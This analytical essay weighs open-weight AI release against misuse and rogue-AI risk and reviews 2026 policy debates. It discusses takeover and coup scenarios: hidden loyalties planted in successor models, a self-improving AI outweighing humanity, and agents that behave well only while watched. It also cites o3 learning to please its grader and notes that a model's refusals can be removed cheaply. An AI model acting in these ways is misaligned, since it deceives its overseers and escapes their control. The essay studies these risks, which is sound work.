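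Commey compares four policies: permanent control, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost none. Each policy's score is its benefits minus its harms, including a penalty for releases that nobody can undo. With the illustrative values, early access for defenders scores slightly higher than immediate publication with safeguards, and permanent control comes third.

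Which option wins depends on the values used. Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values, and publication with safeguards won in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, permanent control in 18.3 percent and publication with few safeguards in 6.8 percent. Commey chose the ranges instead of measuring them, so these percentages are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanent control won about as often as publication with safeguards.

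Permanent control came out best only 2.5 percent of the time when opportunistic misuse was in the lowest quarter of its range, but 38.2 percent when it was in the highest. So withholding makes the most sense when many unskilled people would misuse the model and skilled people can't easily find another. Safeguards can be worth including even though experts can remove them, because they deter casual misuse.

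Early access helps only if defenders get their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

If defenders take about five months on average (μ = 2.5) and adversaries about a year (λ = 0.95), a one-year head start works 70 percent of the time and a four-month head start about half the time. If defenders instead need two years and adversaries three months, the chance of success is about 11 percent, and a longer head start hardly changes it.

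The R Street Institute's *Model Panic* treats Mythos Preview as a test of whether limiting one provider controls an ability or only determines who can use it easily. Project Glasswing gained Anthropic a head start of about four months, which GLM-5.3 ended without Anthropic's consent. The unrepaired flaws in Anthropic's ledger suggest that μ was the bigger problem.

Open weights also do well in the model partly because Commey counts privacy, competition and local control as benefits of release, and these have nothing to do with policing. When these benefits were small, permanent control won 31.5 percent of the time, compared with 6.5 percent when they were large. A defense of premise 6 based on the model would need to exclude them.

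### The missing analysis of rogue AI

Commey considers only human attackers and defenders. Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside as speculative, and Toner writes that her argument doesn't cover it and that she is less confident adaptation would work in that case. Tse and colleagues leave out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Some of the most careful work on publishing weights therefore addresses only the misuse version of the policing argument.

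A lack of evidence in either direction is a weak basis for premise 6. Publishing weights could help against rogue AI by letting more researchers look for hidden goals. It could also make rogue AI harder to stop. OpenAI switched off its own runaway agents in July, but no developer could do that to agents built on open weights, and those agents could download copies of themselves instead of having to steal them.

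Against a system that goes rogue inside a leading company, open models that trail it by months may make little difference either way.

### Power as a cost of restriction

Keeping AI closed may prevent some attacks but still leave too much power with the people who control it. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the risk of AI-assisted weapons seriously but objects that a handful of private companies are becoming the ones who decide who can work on the most advanced AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (Konwinski, 2026), he rejects "openness at all costs" and calls for a well-funded research commons.

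The most detailed account of how this could end badly is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and two colleagues. Like *Gradual Disempowerment*, it starts from the fact that rulers need soldiers, officials and workers, whom AI could replace. It describes three dangers. A head of state could insist that military robots put presidential orders above the law. The chief executive of an AI company could have its systems build a hidden loyalty into their successors, which would pass it on until it reached the army's systems. Or a few people could keep the best AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack the military's machines.

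A coup of this kind could also lead to a rogue AI. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them when they couldn't easily use other people to control it. If its goals were not what they thought, it could take over from them.

Having several closed developers makes a coup harder, since no company's leaders have the only advanced AI, but Forethought still sees a serious risk. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) adds that dividing control works only if no single coalition can block every way of recovering. A government might buy from three AI companies that all run on one cloud provider's machines.

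Publishing weights would reduce the third danger by ending exclusive access, at least to abilities a few months old. It would do much less about the other two. Outsiders could search a published model for hidden loyalties, but they would also need to check the copy running in the army's robots. Closed models can also have rules against helping with a coup. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policies prohibit assisting illegitimate concentrations of power. A plotter could train such a rule out of an open-weight model, though the leaders of a company with a closed model might be able to order an exception for themselves.

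Forethought's recommendations fall between secrecy and publication. It wants AI companies to give several independent parties access to their most advanced AI capabilities. A legislature, a court or a rival company could get this access without the weights becoming public. Forethought also wants governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier, and to avoid a single central AI project unless they need one to reduce other risks.

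Publishing weights also doesn't change who has the computers needed to run them. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models could increase competition among companies that build on them, but were unlikely to make the markets for chips and computing less concentrated. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75 percent of the world's computing capacity. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. A hospital that could afford 64 chips could run one copy, while a company with 100,000 could run about 1,560.

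Zuckerberg's version of the policing argument relies on large institutions being able to run AI on a greater scale than criminals can, but the same advantage would let those institutions outmatch everyone else too. Published weights would give a political opposition the same software as the government, but not the means to run it on the same scale.

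## Policy positions built on the argument

The US government took its first official position on open weights before it had much evidence about the offense–defense balance. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, published a report on models with widely available weights. The agency considered their marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues had proposed that February. It advised against restrictions for the time being and recommended that the government collect evidence, watch for signs of growing danger and be ready to act.

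The Trump administration went from tolerating open models to encouraging them in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The administration argued that startups and researchers need open models, that many organizations can't send sensitive data to a closed provider, and that American models might become the world's standard. None of these reasons depends on AIs stopping other AIs. The plan left developers to decide whether to publish their models.

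A week later Zuckerberg warned, as Nolan reported, that superintelligence would require Meta to be careful about which models it published. This is hard to reconcile with his 2024 argument, which assumed that everyone would have similar models. If the most capable models are too dangerous to publish, the defense can't rely on that assumption. Because Zuckerberg promised superintelligence for everyone and then described smart glasses, Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* doubted that he had thought about such systems at all.

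### The letter of July 24, 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which rivaled the products of Anthropic and OpenAI. Officials in Washington reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 24, three days before anyone could download Kimi K3, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signers by early August, including Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

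The letter relies on the misuse version of the policing argument and applies it only to hacking. The signers don't discuss biological weapons. They come closest to the rogue-AI version when they warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

The argument is strong against the policy that the signers feared most, a ban on using open weights that have already been published. Once Moonshot has published its weights, a gang will ignore such a ban, but a hospital will obey it. In the notation of premise 5, the ban lowers *D* and leaves *A* unchanged. The loss would be small for a hospital that can afford a good closed model and large for one that can't.

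The same reasoning doesn't show that Moonshot should have published Kimi K3. Publication raises both *A* and *D*, and the letter has no estimate of either. The signers argue that because defenders need capable models, governments should not restrict open ones, but they don't consider whether vetted access to closed models would meet that need.

They ask policymakers for more computing power for startups and researchers, public investment in shared datasets and testing tools, no "premature restrictions" on open models, and protection for distillation as a normal way of improving models. They also want safeguards tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for a product that its maker can recall, but with published weights, harm would be demonstrated only after it was too late to withhold the model.

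Huang made the case on Capitol Hill on July 28. Senator Mark Warner, a member of the Intelligence Committee, found it compelling and said he wasn't sure "this is a genie we can put back in the bottle", according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Nvidia may gain financially from open models, because customers who spend less on software have more to spend on chips.

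### Amodei's case for testing

Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27 that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signers that a ban on business use would be pointless, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". It would mainly protect American AI companies from competition, including Anthropic, which sells closed models.

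He mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. This fear has little to do with open weights, and he thinks the most dangerous model might be one that a government trains in secret and gives to its army. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which he says can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones.

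Misuse and misalignment come second. Here he does think open models may be riskier. He used his biology example to dispute the signers' assumption that broad access favors defenders. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

Amodei didn't say what should happen to a model that fails. A closed developer could add monitoring or restrict the model to vetted customers. Neither works for weights that strangers will download, so an open developer would have to retrain the model until it passed or not publish it. A binding test would in effect ban the publication of some models, and it would stop open models more often than equally capable closed ones. This is compatible with his opposition to banning open models as a category, but the signers have strong reason to care where the pass mark is set.

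He also expects too much from testing when he suggests that it can settle whether access favors attackers or defenders. Tests before release measure the attacker's gain much better than the defender's, because a laboratory can measure how often a model breaks into a test network but not how long hospitals will take to install patches. In 2026, defenders were losing most of their time at the installation stage.

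Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to be effective, so China's government would have to take part. He thought limited cooperation on biological weapons was possible because China has the same interest in preventing them.

### "Too powerful to centralize"

The dispute became more personal in mid-August. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast co-hosted by David Sacks, by then the former White House AI adviser, that he had heard Amodei expected Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this, and Amodei answered Baker's broader criticisms in a long post on X.

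Sacks responded that Amodei considers advanced AI too powerful to distribute, while "we believe it is too powerful to centralize." He said a federal testing agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses, and that models would sit in long queues while China tested nothing. He also accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only a large company could follow. Sacks is a technology investor, so he has a stake in rules that are easy on startups.

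His slogan presents a choice between two dangers, but AI could be too powerful for either arrangement. A model that helps a novice make a virus is dangerous whether everyone has it or only one government does. Someone who believes this will look for ways to limit the people who control AI without giving it to everybody, which is roughly Amodei's position. In his post, Amodei wrote that institutions such as courts can also disperse power. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports his argument that open weights merely shift power toward whoever has the most chips. Amodei supported a body like FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed something similar on July 14, with industry funding and federal oversight.

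Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, objected that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. This is a reasonable response to the claim that regulation must create monopolies, but it doesn't address Sacks's point about time. If American companies are four months ahead of Chinese ones, a 30-day wait that applies only to the Americans uses up a quarter of the lead. Testing a model while its developer is still training it would reduce the wait.

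Sacks's argument is about power over people. Even if he is right that no company should control AI, it does not follow that widely distributed AIs would stop an AI that nobody controls. Zuckerberg tried to argue that they would.

### A superintelligent lawyer for everyone

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone* on August 10, days after a Meta model had hacked another company (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). He begins by rejecting what he understands to be the usual goal of alignment research, a single benevolent superintelligence. He argues that people's values conflict, so no one system could be good to everybody.

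That is true of questions such as how high taxes should be, but people who disagree about taxes nearly all want to stay alive and be able to change their government. An AI that respected those shared wishes would be aligned in a much more modest sense, and his argument gives no reason to think such an AI is impossible.

He proposes a balance of power instead. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everyone had one, he expects courts would be fairer than today, when one side can often afford much better lawyers than the other.

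The example works best if extra legal skill stops helping at some point. Once both lawyers have found every relevant law and fact, a better lawyer adds nothing, and the court can decide the case on its merits. If extra skill always helps, the result depends on who can buy more skill, and Meta plans to sell extra computing power by auction. Suppose a tenant uses the free version, worth 1 unit of effort, and the landlord pays for 20 units. If each side's chance of winning were proportional to its effort, as in the earlier formula for defense, the tenant would win 1 case in 21.

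Like the comparison of Brin's rival AIs to lawyers, the example needs a judge whom both sides obey. It also assumes that both superintelligent lawyers are loyal to their clients, which matters more for the rogue-AI version. The example shows how loyal AIs might balance each other, but the rogue-AI version needs an account of what happens when some AIs are not loyal.

Zuckerberg makes the same argument about hacking. He thinks one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but that systems would become safer than they are today if everyone had one. He says Hugging Face relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". By Hugging Face's own account, it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, which is a different and easier task.

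### From adoption to alignment

Zuckerberg then applies the balance-of-power argument to AI systems. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have different agents, each "aligned to their goals", which would check and compete with one another as companies do in an economy. He also wants several leading laboratories to supply models with different values, as a further check. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train a powerful model and keep it for itself, because no other system could check it.

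This requires trustworthy agents, and he argues that the market will supply them because people won't hand sensitive tasks to an agent they don't trust, and won't trust one that acts against their interests. If billions of people use and scrutinize personal superintelligent agents, he concludes, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests."

The first half of this argument is plausible, since an agent that kept losing its users' money would have few users. The conclusion doesn't follow, because adoption depends on what users believe about an agent, and those beliefs can be wrong. Adoption is good evidence of alignment only if a misaligned agent would behave badly where its users can see it.

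Suppose a new kind of agent has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and an aligned agent has a 90 percent chance of winning a billion users. If a misaligned agent would visibly cheat its customers and have only a 5 percent chance of winning that many, then an agent with a billion users is 95 percent likely to be aligned. If a misaligned agent would behave well while anyone was checking and have an 80 percent chance, then an agent with a billion users is only 53 percent likely to be aligned.

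The second case is a serious possibility because OpenAI's o3 learned to please its grader in experiments, and a customer's approval is also a kind of grade. Approval can even reward a fault such as flattery. After OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, it said the small group of users who had tried the update beforehand seemed to like it.

Scrutiny by billions of people still has some value. If users checked a billion tasks and found no betrayal, they could be 95 percent confident that the rate of betrayal on similar tasks was below about 3 in a billion. But none of those tasks would have given an agent a realistic chance to seize power, and the policing argument depends on agents staying loyal when they do have such a chance.

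People also use products they don't trust. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* describes Meta's social networks as hugely profitable but "more tolerated than they are admired". Someone whose employer, bank and friends all deal through AI agents may adopt one because it is hard to manage without one.

Making AI perfectly loyal to its users would not prevent them from misusing it. Zuckerberg defines alignment as helping people pursue their own goals, within "important legal and safety boundaries". Without the boundaries, an agent that helped a swindler defraud people would fit his definition, so preventing the fraud depends on them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove those boundaries.

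### One system against everyone else

Zuckerberg raises the most serious objection to his own plan. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, any laboratory that doesn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same electricity. It could then outweigh "everyone else combined" while running on a fraction of the world's computers. Premise 1 would then fail in much the way Yudkowsky described in 2008.

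A self-improving AI can outweigh everyone else with a very small share of the world's computing power. Suppose it has a share *s* and uses that share *r* times as efficiently as everyone else uses theirs. If intelligence simply added up, the AI would outweigh the rest when *sr* is greater than 1 − *s*, which is the same as *s* being greater than 1/(1 + *r*). With *r* = 100, that threshold is just under 1 percent.

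Zuckerberg proposes that Meta, other laboratories and cloud companies build enough computing capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement and still leave the "significant majority" for people to use toward their own goals. But if that majority is 80 percent and *r* is 100, the self-improving AI has 25 times as much effective power as everyone else. The plan can work only if the AI's discoveries quickly reach the agents that people use, which would keep *r* low.

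The table shows how quickly they would have to arrive if efficiency doubled every month. The rate is an illustration.

| Delay before people's agents get each improvement | Self-improving AI's advantage in efficiency | Largest share of computing power it can have without outweighing everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 times | 50% |
| 1 month | 2 times | 33% |
| 2 months | 4 times | 20% |
| 4 months | 16 times | 6% |
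| 8 months | 256 times | 0.4% |

An 80–20 split would allow people's agents to be up to two months behind, but open-weight models have trailed by about three to eight months. Zuckerberg also considers a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", so the companies that find the improvements would have a strong commercial reason not to share them within two months.

Sharing the self-improving AI's designs also carries a risk. If people's agents run on designs that the AI produced, the agents meant to keep it in check may contain flaws that it put there or have the same flaws it does.

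He also mentions that several laboratories might reach self-improvement at about the same time and their systems might check each other. He doesn't rely on this, because he sees no clear reason to expect benevolence from a superintelligence that people don't direct. Yet he also writes that any AI improving itself is "by definition" advancing its own goals. That definition is odd, since engineers could tell an AI only to make chips more efficient. But if he is right, his plan puts an AI with its own goals inside every leading laboratory and gives it a large share of the machines.

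For that case he wants laboratories to watch the AI's objectives and, at any sign of harmful behavior, "coordinate and adjust appropriately". He doesn't explain how they would coordinate. He writes elsewhere that delaying American releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead. The petition *Pacing the Frontier*, published on July 28, asked Washington to prepare for this situation by supporting international tools for slowing automated AI research. Its 1,324 signers, all employees of leading AI companies, included Amodei, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and Dawn Song (Meta's vice president of AI research).

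### Who controls everyone's AI

Most of Zuckerberg's essay, whose title promises AI for everyone, is about a service that Meta would run. Meta would offer billions of people free or cheap personal agents and publish the weights of "some" models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* reported that Meta was opening a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and would follow it with a version of Muse Spark 1.2. The essay therefore defends premise 6 much less fully than it defends the prediction that many AIs will keep each other in check.

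Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decentralized AI for decades, made a similar objection on the day the essay came out. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he agreed with the goal but argued that balancing power among a system's users does not balance control over the system itself. If every agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's terms, Meta can change them all.

A billion agents, each with a different owner, may also be copies of one model with the same flaws. Byrnes's reply to LeCun, that powerful good AIs may not exist, applies here almost unchanged.

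Platformer, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, criticized Zuckerberg for turning safety into a question of who has AI instead of whether anyone can control it. The column compares AI to the dragons in a television series, where one family's monopoly brings a brutal peace and a divided supply brings civil war. This comparison treats AI mostly as a weapon, so it leaves out the best part of Zuckerberg's case, which is that AI can also repair software. Zuckerberg proposes to adjust if harmful examples begin to appear, but Platformer is right that he never explains how his plan would deal with a harm too large to learn from, such as an engineered pandemic.

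Platformer also notes that his requests to government match Meta's interests: faster data center construction, looser rules on training data and legal protection for distillation. Two of his other proposals would help defenders regardless of who else benefits. Laboratories would give the government unfinished versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems early, and would lend it engineers to do the work.

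A head start of a month or two would probably not be enough. In Commey's formula, one month succeeds 18 percent of the time and two months 32 percent, even with the faster defenders from the earlier example. Giving defenders access during training could add months to the head start without delaying the release. The plan for a fully private mode, in which even Meta can't see what an agent does, would work against the accompanying proposal that laboratories help the police identify people who misuse their systems.

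He favors a balance of power except among countries, where he wants the United States to lead. Like Amodei, he supports continued export controls on chips.

### American policy on open weights

The US government has controlled closed models more tightly than open ones. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The company couldn't check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The restriction was temporary, but it showed customers abroad how suddenly they could lose a closed model, whereas no such order could have disabled copies of the open model GLM-5.2.

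President Trump signed an executive order on June 3 that asks developers to let the government test their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. Officials showed companies the resulting framework on August 4. It covers only closed models and states that it does not restrict open models after release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

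The government therefore exempts open models, whose developers couldn't correct a mistake after release, and reviews models whose developers could. A practical reason is that a voluntary program depends on companies that want the government's goodwill, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that "China doesn't care about that." But the exemption covers American open models too. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit an open model. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials told the industry they might extend the framework to open models later.

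Washington has considered many more measures on Chinese models than it has adopted. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes the two main proposals in Congress, and the table adds the steps officials have considered.

| Measure | What it would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Order on hosting | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | Considered in 2025 |
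| Entity List | Cut off American dealings with a listed developer unless the government grants a license | No Chinese open-weight developer added over distillation by mid-October 2026 |
| China FIREWALL Act | Bar federal agencies from using Chinese models, or software built on them | Introduced October 1, 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's 2027 defense bill | Bar the Defense Department from using models by ten named Chinese developers, or models derived from them | Proposal, not law, in mid-October 2026 |

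By then the full House had passed its version of the defense bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*).

Both proposals in Congress limit only what the government buys. Federal agencies can usually afford another model, so defenders would lose less than under a general ban, and the FIREWALL Act makes exceptions for security research. The rules on derived models could also affect private buyers, because a small company that builds a security product on GLM-5.3 would lose its federal customers and might drop the model for its other customers.

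In a joint report on Chinese models published on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use the models widely because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative. The chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Small American carriers kept buying that equipment after a congressional warning in 2012 because it was affordable and worked. In their first group of recommendations, the chairmen call for building an American alternative.

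The report also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. This matters for the policing argument because a model with a hidden flaw is a worse defender than its test scores suggest. An American open-weight model might remove that worry, but attackers could download it too.

The firmest American action is a chip export rule that took effect on November 19. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, wants to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing export controls. The rule doesn't restrict published weights, but it may make the next Chinese model harder to train. If it works, it will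 lengthen the capability lag, which would give defenders more time to prepare but would also leave open models further behind any system that goes rogue inside an American company.

### Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of the most capable open-weight models. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document how they built them. It exempts open-source models from part of this requirement unless they pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

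A common estimate of the number of operations needed to train a model is six times the parameters it uses for each fragment of text, multiplied by the number of fragments it learns from. A model that used 100 billion parameters and learned from 20 trillion fragments would need about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Its developer would have to test it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights were public.

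The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026, including by fining a developer or requiring it to withdraw a model. Withdrawal would end official distribution, but existing copies would stay in use. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a model as a new provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original. Removing GLM-5.3's refusals, at about $1,200, would take far less.

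China has let its companies publish some of the world's strongest open-weight models, but the government may soon gain more control over what they release. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft would exempt technology already published as open source or in papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or paid interfaces. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims.

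The exemption covers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, since no license could recall models that have already been released. A future model that uses a listed technology might need Beijing's approval before its developer publishes the weights. The government could make that approval depend on a safety test, which would be a starting point for Amodei's idea of global testing. It could also refuse approval for commercial or military reasons. Foreign hospitals that rely on Chinese models would then keep their existing copies but get no newer ones. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.
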